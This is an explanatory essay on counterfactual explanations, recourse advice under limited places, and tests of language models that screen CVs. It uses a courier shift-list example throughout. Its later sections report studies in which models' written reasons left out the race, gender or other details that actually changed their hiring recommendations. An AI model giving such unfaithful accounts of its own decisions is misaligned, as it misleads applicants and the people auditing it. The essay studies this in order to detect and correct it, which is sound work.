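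*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons, and finds that nearly all existing methods produce one type of sufficient reason. Roughly, these methods identify a change that would be enough to alter the result. Either higher reliability or a higher rating would have been enough for D, so neither was necessary, and showing D only one of these changes doesn't explain what counted against D.

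US credit law instead requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Barocas and colleagues explain that the official guidance suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with those of people who only just passed. For D, that person is C, who has 54 points for reliability to D's 48, and 32 for rating to D's 36. The principal reason is therefore reliability, even if improving the rating would have been easier. This would point D towards the attendance record, though the law allows lenders to be vague, for instance by naming "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short or too long.

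Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactuals do help people contest decisions. A company may hold tens of thousands of items about someone, and a counterfactual shows which of them could have changed the result, so the person knows where to look for mistakes. For this purpose it also makes sense to ignore causal links between the items. A pay rise tends to increase savings, but a mistyped salary doesn't change the bank balance. D's false absences likewise lowered the reliability figure without changing the rating.

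When the aim is to find mistakes, the software could look for the most likely errors that would have changed the result, instead of the easiest improvements. An app that sometimes crashes may record false absences fairly often, while an average of several hundred ratings is less likely to be badly wrong. The software would then direct D to the attendance log, even in the city where the distance measure leads to advice about ratings.

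Counterfactuals can also provide evidence about the rule. In the law school test, the counterfactuals for two Black students included changing their race to white, which showed that race affected their predictions. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, since other changes may have been smaller. Wachter and colleagues say that testing a model for bias requires statistical evidence about many people.

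A worker who gets two counterfactuals can calculate part of the formula. D would get the same result from a rise of 0.033 in reliability or 0.05 in rating, so reliability must count 1.5 times as much. If a software update had swapped the published weights, C would need a rise of 0.05 in reliability or 0.033 in rating to get the shift. C could tell from the two figures together, but not from either alone, that rating now counts for more.

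Companies have a reason to limit this advice, since Barocas and colleagues warn that too many explanations will eventually reveal a model. Ustun and colleagues mention a crowdsourced attempt to reconstruct the SCHUFA credit score. A platform that has already published its weights has less reason to limit the advice it gives.

Counterfactuals don't show whether the platform should have used a different model. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) cites work showing that advice calculated for one model may not hold for another equally accurate model. This makes the advice unreliable for someone trying to change their result. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it may also give someone contesting the decision a ground for complaint, but the person would need results from both models to discover the discrepancy.

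D therefore needs the twenty attendance entries, the platform's definition of an absence, and the weights and cut-off it applied that day. D also needs to know where each entry came from. If the app reported the absences, D can ask for its crash logs, but a restaurant's report would call for different evidence. Wachter and colleagues recommend that companies log the state of the model unless they calculate counterfactuals when they make the decision.

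With this information, a counterfactual is more useful if D chooses it. D could ask for the score without just one of the disputed absences. From the answer, 87, D would learn that proving a single app failure is enough to show that they lost the shift because of the mistake. The EU Court of Justice's ruling in Dun & Bradstreet allows explanations of this kind but doesn't specify who should choose the data. If the platform limits these questions to entries the worker disputes, it can answer them without letting anyone test the model at will.

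## Advice when places are limited

Suppose the platform tells D, E and F, the three couriers without a shift, to raise their scores to 87 points, one above the cut-off, by improving their attendance. This is sound advice for each of them, because any one who did this alone would take C's shift. But if all three follow it, A and B keep their shifts, C loses one despite still scoring 86, and D, E and F tie for the only place left.

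| Courier | Score before | Shift before | Rise in reliability (percentage points) | Score after | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93 | yes | 0 | 93 | yes |
| B | 90 | yes | 0 | 90 | yes |
| C | 86 | yes | 0 | 86 | no |
| D | 84 | no | 5 | 87 | one chance in three |
| E | 80 | no | 12 | 87 | one chance in three |
| F | 76 | no | 18 | 87 | one chance in three |

F has to improve more than three times as much as D for the same chance. The platform gets more reliable work from three couriers without adding a shift, so it has little reason of its own to warn them. Methods that calculate recourse for one person at a time produce this kind of advice because they assume that nobody else will act.

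### Whom to advise and which score to name

Jabbari describes the problem for a good that only a fraction α of people can have. For the evening shifts, α is 3/6 and the old cut-off, t₀, is 86. For each rejected person x, the operator decides whether to advise them (ρ(x) = 1) or not (ρ(x) = 0), and which score, q(x), to name.

Everyone who receives advice then makes the cheapest change that reaches the named score, as long as it costs no more than a budget B. The operator then recalculates the cut-off so that the fraction α still succeeds. In the example, the new cut-off, t₁, is 87. If several people score exactly t₁, a lottery decides between them, and each succeeds with probability

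β = (α − share of people above t₁) / (share of people at t₁) = (3/6 − 2/6) / (3/6) = 1/3

Validity, V, is the share of the initially rejected people who succeed under the new cut-off. Cost, C, is their average effort, including the effort of those who fail. The operator looks for the advice with the lowest value of C − λV, where a larger λ gives success more weight relative to effort.

Both averages include people who received no advice, so validity is one third whether the platform advises all three couriers or only D. However, advising only D takes a seventh of the effort.

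Naming a higher score can also save effort. For example, if no courier can raise their reliability by more than 12 percentage points, F cannot reach 87 and can avoid a futile attempt.

| Advice | Who acts | Total rise in reliability (percentage points) | Who gets C's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reach 87", to everyone who can | D and E | 17 | D or E, by lot |
| "Reach 91", to everyone who can | D | 12 | D |
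| "Reach 87", to D only | D | 5 | D |

The target of 91 saves effort because E can't reach it and doesn't try, but D has to improve more than twice as much as necessary. The saving also depends on E knowing that 91 is out of reach.

With six couriers, a computer could try every combination of advice. With thousands of people there are too many combinations. The usual optimisation methods don't work either, because they make small changes and check whether the result improves. Raising a score from 85 to 85.9 changes nothing, while raising it to 86.1 wins a place. Jabbari's algorithm therefore replaces success and failure with a probability that rises gradually around the cut-off. It also gives each person a weight between 0 and 1 for receiving advice, instead of a yes or no.

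The algorithm then repeats several steps, 500 times in the experiments. It works out the easiest way for each person to reach their current target, and finds the new cut-off at which the expected number of successes equals the number of places. It then slightly adjusts the formulas that set targets and weights, in the direction that lowers C − λV. Each adjustment also moves the cut-off, which must rise when the advice pushes scores up because the number of places is fixed. The algorithm calculates this rise using the implicit function theorem, a standard result in calculus, and accounts for it in every adjustment. At the end it advises the people whose weight is at least one half. It may not find the best possible advice.

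### Who gains and who loses

Jabbari tested the algorithm on four real datasets about income and credit and on two artificial populations. The software calculated what would happen if people changed their records, usually with places for 40% of the people, but nobody actually followed any advice. None of the data concerns the allocation of work.

Following advice aimed at the old cut-off took effort but barely raised validity above the level without advice. This was almost inevitable, because people who follow such advice end up exactly at the old cut-off, while nearly everyone who already had a place scores higher and keeps it. If D, E and F had aimed for 86 instead of 87, they would have entered a four-way lottery with C.

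Asking people to do more helped. On ACSIncome, a dataset of about 196,000 people in California, raising the limit on requested changes from 0.25 to 1.5 increased validity from 9.6% to 51.4%. (A change of 1 is equivalent to moving one numerical feature by one standard deviation.) The average change requested rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same target score achieved about the same validity with an average change of 0.61. A single published target is also much easier to explain to workers than thousands of personal ones.

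These gains displaced people who already had places. If 51.4% of the rejected 60% succeed, they fill places equal to about 31% of the population. Only 9% of the population, out of the 40% who had places before, can then keep them, so roughly three quarters of the original holders would lose theirs. Jabbari acknowledges that such people may lose out, but validity excludes them. On the shift list, 100% validity would mean that D, E and F replaced A, B and C. High validity is therefore a questionable goal for a platform whose current couriers depend on their shifts just as much.

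Advising fewer people saved a lot of effort and lowered validity only slightly. In one artificial population, the algorithm's selective advice required an average effort of 0.148 and had a validity of 13.9%. Giving the same targets to everyone who could reach them raised the average effort to 0.223 and validity to 14.4%.

But on Adult, a dataset about income in the US, the algorithm advised 83.9% of the rejected men who could reach the old cut-off within the budget, compared with 66.7% of such women. Validity rose by about 23 percentage points for men and 11 for women. Jabbari had not included equality in the objective, so it did not penalise the gap. An employer that distributed career advice this way might well face a discrimination claim.

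### Advice that has to last

Job applicants often try again months after a rejection, when new people are competing too. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this over 50 rounds, starting with 100 people. In each round, the ten highest scorers got a place and left, the others received advice on how to reach the last cut-off, and between 8 and 12 newcomers joined. The researchers measured "recourse reliability", the share of people who got a place among those who expected one because they had reached the previous cut-off.

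The cut-off stays the same only if the number of people who reach it each round matches the number of places. If 15 people reach it and there are 10 places, 5 of them will have done the work without getting a place. If only 6 reach it, the cut-off falls, and some of them will have done more than they needed to.

When simulated people followed the advice exactly, recourse reliability fell over time. It was close to zero when about half or more of the rejected people acted on their advice and at least nine newcomers arrived per round. But the cut-off hardly moved in these runs, because so many people tied at or near it. A platform therefore can't infer from a steady cut-off that its advice still works.

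In this simulation the winners leave, as applicants do when they get a permanent job. But couriers A and B come back every week, so Jabbari's model fits a shift list better, although it covers only one round. The two success rates also aren't comparable. If the platform advises only D and D gets the shift, recourse reliability is 100% but Jabbari's validity is one third.

Ceccon and colleagues tried to keep advice valid over time by using reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. One part of their program chooses a target score. The other works out which changes would reach it, and learns from people's attempts which features are hard to change. The operator decides how many rounds the advice must remain valid.

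In the simulation, advice aimed at the last cut-off worked for only about 40% of the people who had carried it out. The new method could raise this to about 95%, but fewer people then managed to carry out the advice, because the method relies on naming scores that only some people can reach. The longer the advice had to stay valid, the fewer people completed it. A platform using the method could truthfully say that 95% of couriers who completed its advice got a shift, even if most had given up before completing it. It should also publish the share of couriers who completed the advice.

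The model can also change. Suppose only E follows the advice and reaches 87 points through better attendance. The platform then retrains its model on recent deliveries, and the weights become 40 for reliability and 60 for rating. E now has 84.7 points, and D, who has changed nothing, gets the third shift with 86. Ferrario and Loi, whose work Fonseca and colleagues describe, call such cases "unfortunate counterfactual events".

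One remedy is to advise workers to do more than the current model requires. E would have been safe under both sets of weights if E had also raised the rating from 0.80 to 0.83, but ratings change slowly. Rawal and colleagues, also cited by Fonseca and colleagues, found a similar trade-off between advice that is easy to follow and advice that stays valid when the data change. The platform could instead keep scoring E with the old weights for a few months, which would shift the burden from the courier to the company that changed the rule.

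### Evidence from job seekers and students

A large experiment with unemployed people in Denmark supports the simulations. Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, studied about 92,000 users of the public employment service's website. Some saw the number of vacancies in their chosen occupations, some saw suggestions for other occupations, and some saw both. A control group saw only general information about the site. The researchers also gave advice to a larger share of job seekers in some regions than in others.

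Advice raised recipients' working hours and earnings by 8.5–9.5% over the following year where fewer than half of job seekers received it, but the gain disappeared where more than three quarters did. Job application records suggest that recipients were competing with each other for similar jobs. *Direct and indirect effects of online job search advice*, an IZA World of Labor summary by the same researchers, puts the gain at "more than 5%", so its exact size is less certain than the pattern.

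This experiment measured real earnings, but the advice was about where to apply rather than how to raise a score. That may be why the advice did not harm people who didn't receive it. They may even have benefited, as competitors moved to other occupations. Courier C would not benefit in this way, because everyone on the shift list wants the same three places.

*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) explains how this crowding can arise. Software that ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker may send many of them to the same vacancy. To avoid this, it would have to consider all job seekers together and limit how often it recommends each vacancy. Similarly, Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2024), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport*, propose recourse that accounts for how people are distributed across the possible records.

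New York City students choose from more than 900 high school programmes, and the city tells them whether their chance of an offer from each one is high (at least 99%), medium or low (under 1%). In *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion*, Chiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) simulated the city recommending every suitable programme to every eligible student. Acceptance rates fell steeply as more students followed the recommendations, even for students whose chance had been rated high. Students with few good programmes nearby were affected most.

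The researchers then used the previous year's applications to calculate how many students they could direct to each programme while keeping the acceptance rate for students with a high chance at 95% or more. Within those limits, they spread the recommendations so that as many students as possible received at least one.

In a randomised trial, 16.4% of the 444 students in the advised group applied to a recommended programme. In the control group of 822, 10.5% applied to a programme that the software would have recommended to them. In the advised group, 5.6% got a place in such a programme, compared with 3.3% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Encouragingly, no recommended programme rejected a student in the advised group, but only about 73 of those students had applied to one, so the trial is weak evidence of what would happen if thousands did.

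A delivery platform with several shifts to fill could spread its couriers in the same way, for example by suggesting Friday evening to D, Saturday lunchtime to E and a neighbouring district to F. This doesn't help when everyone needs the same evening, because spreading the advice doesn't create more shifts.

*Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2025) examines whether moving places between lenders would also help. It simulates 200 rejected people and 15 lenders, each with its own model and a limited number of places. People benefited more the less they had to change. With the original distribution of places, the best overall assignment achieved 84% of the benefit people would have had if everyone could use the lender that was easiest for them. Moving places to the lenders that suited people best raised this to 100%, and a version that discouraged large moves reached 95%.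 Reaching 100% was possible only because there were as many places as people. A platform also has less freedom to move places than these simulated lenders, since it needs couriers when customers order food.

In another test, on criminal justice data, Khotanlou and colleagues gave more weight to people with difficult changes to make. This doubled the benefit for the worst-off person who got a place and reduced the total benefit by only 3.4%. Giving more weight to F's interests may therefore reduce the other couriers' benefit less than one might expect, though this trade-off depends on the data and on how the researchers convert effort into benefit.

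### What an operator can promise

The Danish results and Jabbari's are reasons to advise only some people, but they don't settle who. Choosing those who need the least effort, such as D, is efficient, but F may then never get any advice. Rotating the advice or drawing lots would be fairer but would take more effort per successful courier.

Selective advice also depends on the platform keeping its weights secret, because otherwise E and F can calculate for themselves how to reach 87. A platform in the EU can choose which couriers it encourages to improve, but it can't refuse E an explanation of the decision on the grounds that it has already given one to D. The argument for limiting advice doesn't apply to corrections. If the platform has wrongly recorded two absences, D should have 90 points however many other couriers are improving.

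Ceccon and colleagues argue that recourse should either be permanent or carry an expiry date, so that people can plan. This is easy when people are not competing for places. A platform that blocks drivers with ratings below 4.5 can promise that anyone above 4.5 will keep access until the end of the year. A promise of work on a shift list requires reserved places. The platform would need six shifts to give D, E and F one each at 87 points without displacing anyone. It could more easily promise to keep the current weights until a certain date. That would protect E from changes caused by retraining the model, but not from competition with D and F.

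Fonseca and colleagues suggest stating the odds: if you make these changes by this date, you have a certain percentage chance of success. Suppose E and F each follow their advice with a probability of one half. D, who reaches 87, then has a one in four chance of facing neither of them, a one in two chance of tying with one, and a one in four chance of tying with both. D's overall chance of a shift is

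1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 58%

Announcing a 58% chance may persuade both E and F to act, which would lower the chance to 33%. A platform with enough data can estimate how couriers will respond and check its forecasts afterwards. If the forecasts are good, roughly 60% of the couriers who saw a chance of about 60% should have got a shift. Broad bands like New York's would be easier to get right.

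A platform without such data can at least warn couriers, for instance, that six of them wanted three shifts last week and that the cut-off will rise if others improve. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) cites several empirical studies in which showing people the level of competition made matching more efficient. A warning takes almost no effort, and without one, telling a courier "reach 87 and you will get a shift" is a false promise. Odds are more useful than a warning to a courier deciding whether to give up a free evening, provided the platform has tested the odds.

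### Why the nearest driver may not get the job

When two drivers are free and two jobs come in at the same time, matching software can pass over the nearest driver, as in Uber's example of two riders and two cars. That makes its decisions hard to explain.

| | Minutes to job X | Minutes to job Y |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Driver 2 | 5 | 9 |

If driver 1 takes X and driver 2 takes Y, they drive 4 + 9 = 13 minutes in total. If they swap, the total is 6 + 5 = 11 minutes. Software that minimises the total therefore sends driver 1 to Y, even though driver 1 is closer to X than driver 2 is.

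If the platform's help page says that the nearest driver gets the job, driver 1 will reasonably suspect an error or a hidden penalty. That rule may be true of most trips, but it doesn't accurately explain this one, because the software compared totals and driver 2's long drive to Y decided the result.

The same sums give a correct counterfactual. With the other three times unchanged, driver 1 gets X if their time to X plus 9 is less than 11, that is, if they are less than 2 minutes away. The sums also show whether a location error mattered. If a GPS error had added one minute to driver 1's time to X, correcting it would have left the assignment the same, but correcting a three-minute error would have changed it.

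The condition that the other times stay the same matters because a car that moves towards X usually gets closer to or further from Y too. If each minute cut from the drive to X added a minute to the drive to Y, driver 1 would get X whenever the drive to X took less than 3 minutes. An answer meant to help drivers decide where to wait should therefore use real positions on the map.

Explaining the match can also reveal where another driver was. If driver 1 learns both totals, 13 and 11, they can subtract their own times and find that driver 2 was 9 minutes from Y and 5 from X. The 2-minute threshold reveals less, because driver 1 can work out from it only that driver 2 was four minutes closer to X than to Y. With dozens of drivers in the same calculation, the totals would reveal much less about any one of them.

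Kurtz (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, notes that only a few works deal with explaining the results of optimisation. The paper extends counterfactual explanations to linear optimisation, which covers problems where software looks for the best total within fixed limits, such as one job per driver. One type of counterfactual in the paper takes about as long to calculate as the original solution, so computing time need not prevent a platform from answering a driver's question.

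*'Why didn't you allocate this task to them?'* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) describes software that distributes tasks in a team by simulating a negotiation, in which each member accepts or rejects proposals according to how much work they involve. A dissatisfied member can propose a different allocation. The software then shows how the negotiation would have continued and why the proposal would have failed, while revealing as little as possible about how much work tasks involve for colleagues. Explanations often became longer when people underestimated how hard a task was for a colleague. Driver 1 would make that mistake if they assumed that driver 2 was close to Y.

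Most participants in the study thought the allocations were fair, and those who objected generally found the explanations understandable and convincing. These explanations are faithful because the software chose the allocation by simulating a negotiation. Uber says it matches drivers by comparing waiting times, so it would be untrue to tell an Uber driver that a colleague would have refused the alternative, though the driver might find that just as convincing.

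## Tests of models that rank people

Courier D's score comes from a formula, so anyone with the records and the weights can check it. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, now read CVs for employers and recommend whom to interview, and they have no such formula to publish. A model can write a reason for each recommendation, but the reason is also generated text and may have little to do with what produced the recommendation. Researchers check this by changing one thing in a file, running the model again and comparing the results.

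### Influences that the stated reasons leave out

A simple test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is to change only the name on a CV. If the recommendation changes and the reasoning mentions neither the name nor what it suggests about the applicant, the reasoning did not faithfully explain the recommendation.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran this test with 111 real CVs from IT workers and models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they gave the models little more than a CV and a warning not to discriminate, names made almost no difference. When they added details a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants, interview rates for otherwise identical CVs differed by up to 12 percentage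 points, in favour of Black and female applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped on 63 CVs, and none of its explanations for them mentioned race or gender. An applicant could therefore have checked every fact in such an explanation without learning the reason for a rejection.

Removing names is not enough, because the models also favoured applicants who listed an alumni group at a historically Black college. The remedy that worked best was to change the model's internal activity. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns that separate Black from White and male from female applicants, and held them at the midpoint while the model processed each CV. This kept the differences below 2.5 points in four open models, but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by up to 3.7 points. An employer that rents a model over the internet can't do this because it can't access the model's internals. The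 method also requires knowing in advance which influences to remove.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find influences that nobody has thought of. The researchers had a language model read 30 applications and propose details that might matter. Their software then wrote two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without, and checked whether the decision changed and whether the reasoning cited the detail. With 1,336 applications for a software engineering job, they found that gender and race each affected decisions in five of seven models, typically by 3 to 5 percentage points, without being mentioned in the reasoning. One model, QwQ-32B, preferred Spanish speakers although the job description didn't ask for Spanish. The method found 85% of the preferences that the researchers deliberately planted in a model, so a model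 that passes the test may still have hidden preferences.

Other studies find different effects of group membership, or none. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs in Singapore. CVs with details suggesting Chinese or Caucasian men did better than those suggesting Malay or Indian women, and asking the models for a rationale did not reliably reduce the gap. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment in which none of 36 planned comparisons between names remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. An employer therefore can't assume that its model favours the same groups, or any group.

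Stated reasons also leave out relevant factors. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, one of them at four reasoning settings. For each of 100 invented clients, the models chose one of 13 financial advisers and named the three client details that mattered most. The researchers then changed each detail in turn to see whether the choice changed. In 58% of responses, an unnamed detail had more influence than at least one of the three named ones. This is a strict test, because it compares the strongest of 15 unnamed details with the weakest of three named ones. The researchers also hid all but one detail to see whether that detail alone produced the same choice. On that measure, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger detail in 76% of responses without reasoning and in 40% at its highest reasoning setting.

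A model's stated reasons still contain useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to make predictions from short profiles, such as whether an employee would soon leave, and to explain each answer. Five other models then guessed what the first model would answer for a slightly different profile. They made 11–37% fewer mistakes with the explanation than without it, but 5–15% of the explanations led all five to guess wrong. Explanations this reliable may be good enough for a company monitoring its software across thousands of decisions, but they are weak support for a rejection letter, because the applicant can't tell whether theirs is misleading.

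An explanation can also cite a reason that had no effect on the decision. If a model's stated reason for rejecting someone is that the CV shows no database experience, a reviewer can test it by adding a line about databases and running the model again. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with quiz questions whose "candidates" were films or people with short profiles. In one group of three models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear effect. In a pilot, about 32% of specific complaints about a missing fact were false, because the profile contained it. A job applicant could appeal against such a reason by pointing to the line in their CV.

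### Counterfactuals from the model itself

An applicant might instead ask the model what would have changed the result. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models' answers to this question on three tasks, one of which was to judge from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. The tasks involved so few details that the researchers could run each model on every combination and find the smallest change that would reverse each decision.

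When the researchers asked for a counterfactual without asking for the smallest change, the models usually named one that worked but was far larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 described the largest allowed house 46% of the time. Similarly, D would learn little from being told that perfect attendance and perfect ratings would have been enough to get a shift. When the researchers did ask for the smallest change, the share of income-task answers that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

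These are older models, and larger models seem to do better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could edit short texts so that their own classification would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When a model identified its reasons first, its edits were closer to what people considered important but changed the classification less often. An employer would do better to change the file and run the model again than to ask the model to guess.

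Sometimes fixed rules make the decision and a language model only writes the letter explaining it. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family refused public housing both for having too many assets and for owning a suitable home. A model's explanation mentions only the assets. If the family spends down its savings and reapplies, it will be refused again. A driver blocked for both an expired document and a low rating would have the same problem if the platform mentioned only the document.

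Arunkumar V tested 20 models on such refusals and measured how often changing the facts they cited would reverse the decision. When more than one reason applied, the rate ranged from 23% for the weakest model to 99% for the strongest. With four or more independent reasons, the leading commercial models averaged only 84%. The stated reasons were usually true, so checking their accuracy did not detect these failures. Asking for every applicable rule raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that started below 90%. Three small models averaged 95% when given the full list of reasons calculated from the rules. A platform that uses fixed rules should therefore have its decision software list the reasons and use the language model only to put them into words.

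### The same file, run again

A ranking is hard to defend on appeal if the same CV would have placed differently on another run. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open models in *Can AI Judge You?*, using 210 artificial CVs for 14 jobs in India. They started from CVs with exactly the required qualifications and removed or added up to three, so they knew which of two CVs was stronger. All four models picked the stronger CV more often when it was shown second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those two models picked the stronger CV less than half the time when it was shown first. In lists of four, the strongest applicant did best when listed last.

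An employer can run each pair of applicants through the model in both orders and treat them as tied if the results differ. Longer lists are harder to test. Roy and colleagues ran all 24 orders of four applicants, but ten applicants can be listed in more than 3.6 million orders. Running ten rotations of the list would at least put each applicant in every position once.

Scoring each CV separately removes the order effect. Scores out of 100 also reflected changes in qualifications better than decisions to shortlist or reject. For one engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed from the CV, but when asked to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted both versions every time.

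Separate scores can still vary for no good reason. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes, but GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 points and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same CV. The researchers picked this example afterwards from many comparisons, so it is poor evidence of caste bias. The 23-point gap is still a serious problem for the applicant with the lower score, whatever caused it, and averages alone would not show it.

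Rewording a model's instructions is most likely to change the result for people near the cut-off. For the income task, Mayne and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 ways, and its answers were stable except in a narrow band around the boundary between yes and no. On a shortlist, the people in that band, such as D with 84 points against a cut-off of 86, have the most reason to appeal.

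*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, even with identical wording. Averaging the scores from several runs reduces this noise, but not any consistent bias.

Switching to another model can also change who gets an interview. Freiesleben and colleagues argued that people may have grounds to contest a result if an equally accurate model would have decided differently. If two models each make the wrong decision about 10 of 100 applicants, they may disagree about as many as 20 of the 100.

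Roy and colleagues provide indirect evidence of such disagreement. The score that best separated a model's interview recommendations from its rejections was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A score of 65 would therefore suggest an interview if it came from MiniMax-M3 and a rejection if it came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers did not establish that the models were equally accurate, and they did not count how often the models disagreed about the same person. An employer could count these disagreements by running a second model on the same applications, and could have someone read the ones on which the models differ.

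### How far a small correction moves someone

A correction should move a person's score in the right direction and by a sensible amount. Testers can easily check the direction by removing a false absence, or adding a qualification that the software missed, and confirming that the score does not fall. D's formula always passes because both weights are positive. The credit model that gave people higher scores for a late payment would have failed this test.

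Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, offer a way to measure the amount. The user first decides how far each number in a record could reasonably vary, and how many places, k, a person can move before it counts as significant. A change is safe if neither it nor any smaller change, up or down, moves the person by more than k places. Local stability is then

size of the set of safe changes / size of the set of all reasonable changes

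and runs from 0 to 1. Suppose courier C's reliability and rating could each be off by up to 0.05, and k is 0, so that any change of place counts. C has 86 points and D has 84, so C falls behind D if the errors cost more than 2 points. On a graph with the size of the reliability error on one axis and the size of the rating error on the other, the reasonable changes fill a square with sides of 0.05. The safe ones fill the triangle in which 60 × reliability error + 40 × rating error is at most 2. Its area is ½ × 0.033 × 0.05, a third of the square, so C's local stability is 0.33. F, who is four points behind E, has a local stability of 0.92.

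The exact calculation quickly becomes too hard with more data or a more complex model, so Campbell and Moskovitch's program uses random samples. It draws thousands of possible changes, ranks the person again after each one and finds the smallest changes that move them too far. It then draws new samples from the area that appears safe. When these give 95% confidence that at least 95% of the area is safe, the program estimates the area's size. The program needs to run the ranking model but doesn't need access to its inner workings.

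Campbell and Moskovitch tested local stability in rankings of basketball players and universities. A model trained to reproduce a website's ranking of 100 NBA players put Nikola Jokić first, but with a local stability of only 0.02 at k = 0. He would have dropped to second with ten more points than his season total of 2,085, three fewer rebounds, and slightly fewer assists, steals and blocks. Joel Embiid's place was unstable at every k tested, apparently because the model was fitted too closely to his unusual season of only 39 games. The top ten computer science departments, ranked by a published formula, all had a local stability of about 1 at k = 5. This doesn't prove that formulas are more stable than learned models, since the data were different too.

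A shift list needs a slightly different measure, which counts the changes that move someone across the cut-off, because C loses an evening's pay by falling from third to fourth place while A loses nothing by falling from first to second. However, this measure is calculated as if everyone else's data were correct. Low stability is not a fault in itself, because close scores will always be sensitive to small errors. The platform could use low stability to decide which records to check before publishing the list, starting with C's and D's.

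### What a replay requires

To replay a decision, a reviewer runs the model again on the stored file and checks whether the result is the same. The reviewer then changes the disputed entry and runs the model again. If the first rerun gives a different result from the original, the second is only weak evidence of the entry's effect, because chance could explain any change.

Exact replay is possible in some cases. Rastogi repeated 1,264 unedited questions on open models with the random element switched off and got the same choice every time. Commercial models are harder to replay. Arunkumar V could not control their randomness setting, and a vendor can also update or withdraw a model before an appeal begins.

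The record must include any past cases that the software looked up. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) tested a model on a request that merited approval. When the lookup returned close variants of the request without their outcomes, the approval rate was 22 percentage points lower than when it returned no cases.

| What to keep | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
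| The CV text as the model received it | File conversion may have lost a line |
| The full instructions, including any text about the company | Added context can change the recommendation |
| Model version, settings and random seed | A different version may give a different score |
| The other candidates and their order | Position can decide a comparison |
| Past cases or other material looked up | It can change the approval rate |
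| The raw answer, the cut-off and the number of places | The score alone doesn't determine who gets an interview |
| Any exception and who approved it | Another applicant may deserve the same exception |

Roy and colleagues stress the last of these. An applicant may get an interview because the CV shows a required qualification or because a manager waived the requirement. If the record doesn't separate the two, a rejected applicant without the qualification can't show that someone else was treated better.

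When exact replay is impossible, the employer can run each file 20 times at the time of the decision and keep all the results. If the original CV led to an interview in 9 of its 20 runs and the corrected one later does so in 19 of 20, the correction very probably mattered. The comparison works only if the model has not changed in the meantime.

### Letting a formula decide

Many of these problems shrink if the language model only reads the CV and a formula makes the decision. The model marks each required qualification as present, absent or unclear, and ordinary software adds up the points. The applicant can then see "SQL: absent" and send the line that proves otherwise. The explanation accurately reflects the formula, and the same marks always produce the same score.

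The marks can be wrong. When Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from a CV, the models detected between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the missing evidence. Those errors favour the applicant whose CV is missing something, and that applicant has no reason to complain. They can also displace another applicant, who would never see that checklist. The employer would have to check a sample of the successful CVs to find these errors. A formula may also undervalue an unusual career that an experienced recruiter would recognise as relevant, so applicants need a way to submit evidence that doesn't fit the checklist.

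### The comparison with human managers

Defenders of screening software can reply that human managers don't give faithful reasons either. There is good evidence that managers' decisions depend on things they would be unlikely to admit. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than identical CVs with Black-sounding names. The employers did not have to explain their choices, so the experiment shows biased decisions rather than unfaithful explanations.

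Adding a manager to the process doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment in the same paper, 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI advice that favoured some racial groups, and followed it up to 90% of the time.

The objection is a good reason not to treat human judgment as the standard that software must match, but a poor reason to accept unfaithful explanations from software. An employer can give a model the same CV under different names thousands of times in an afternoon, whereas a manager can't forget a CV and read it afresh. A model can also repeat the same mistake at every employer that uses it, while an applicant rejected by one manager may find that the next has different prejudices.

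### From the laboratory to an employer's own software

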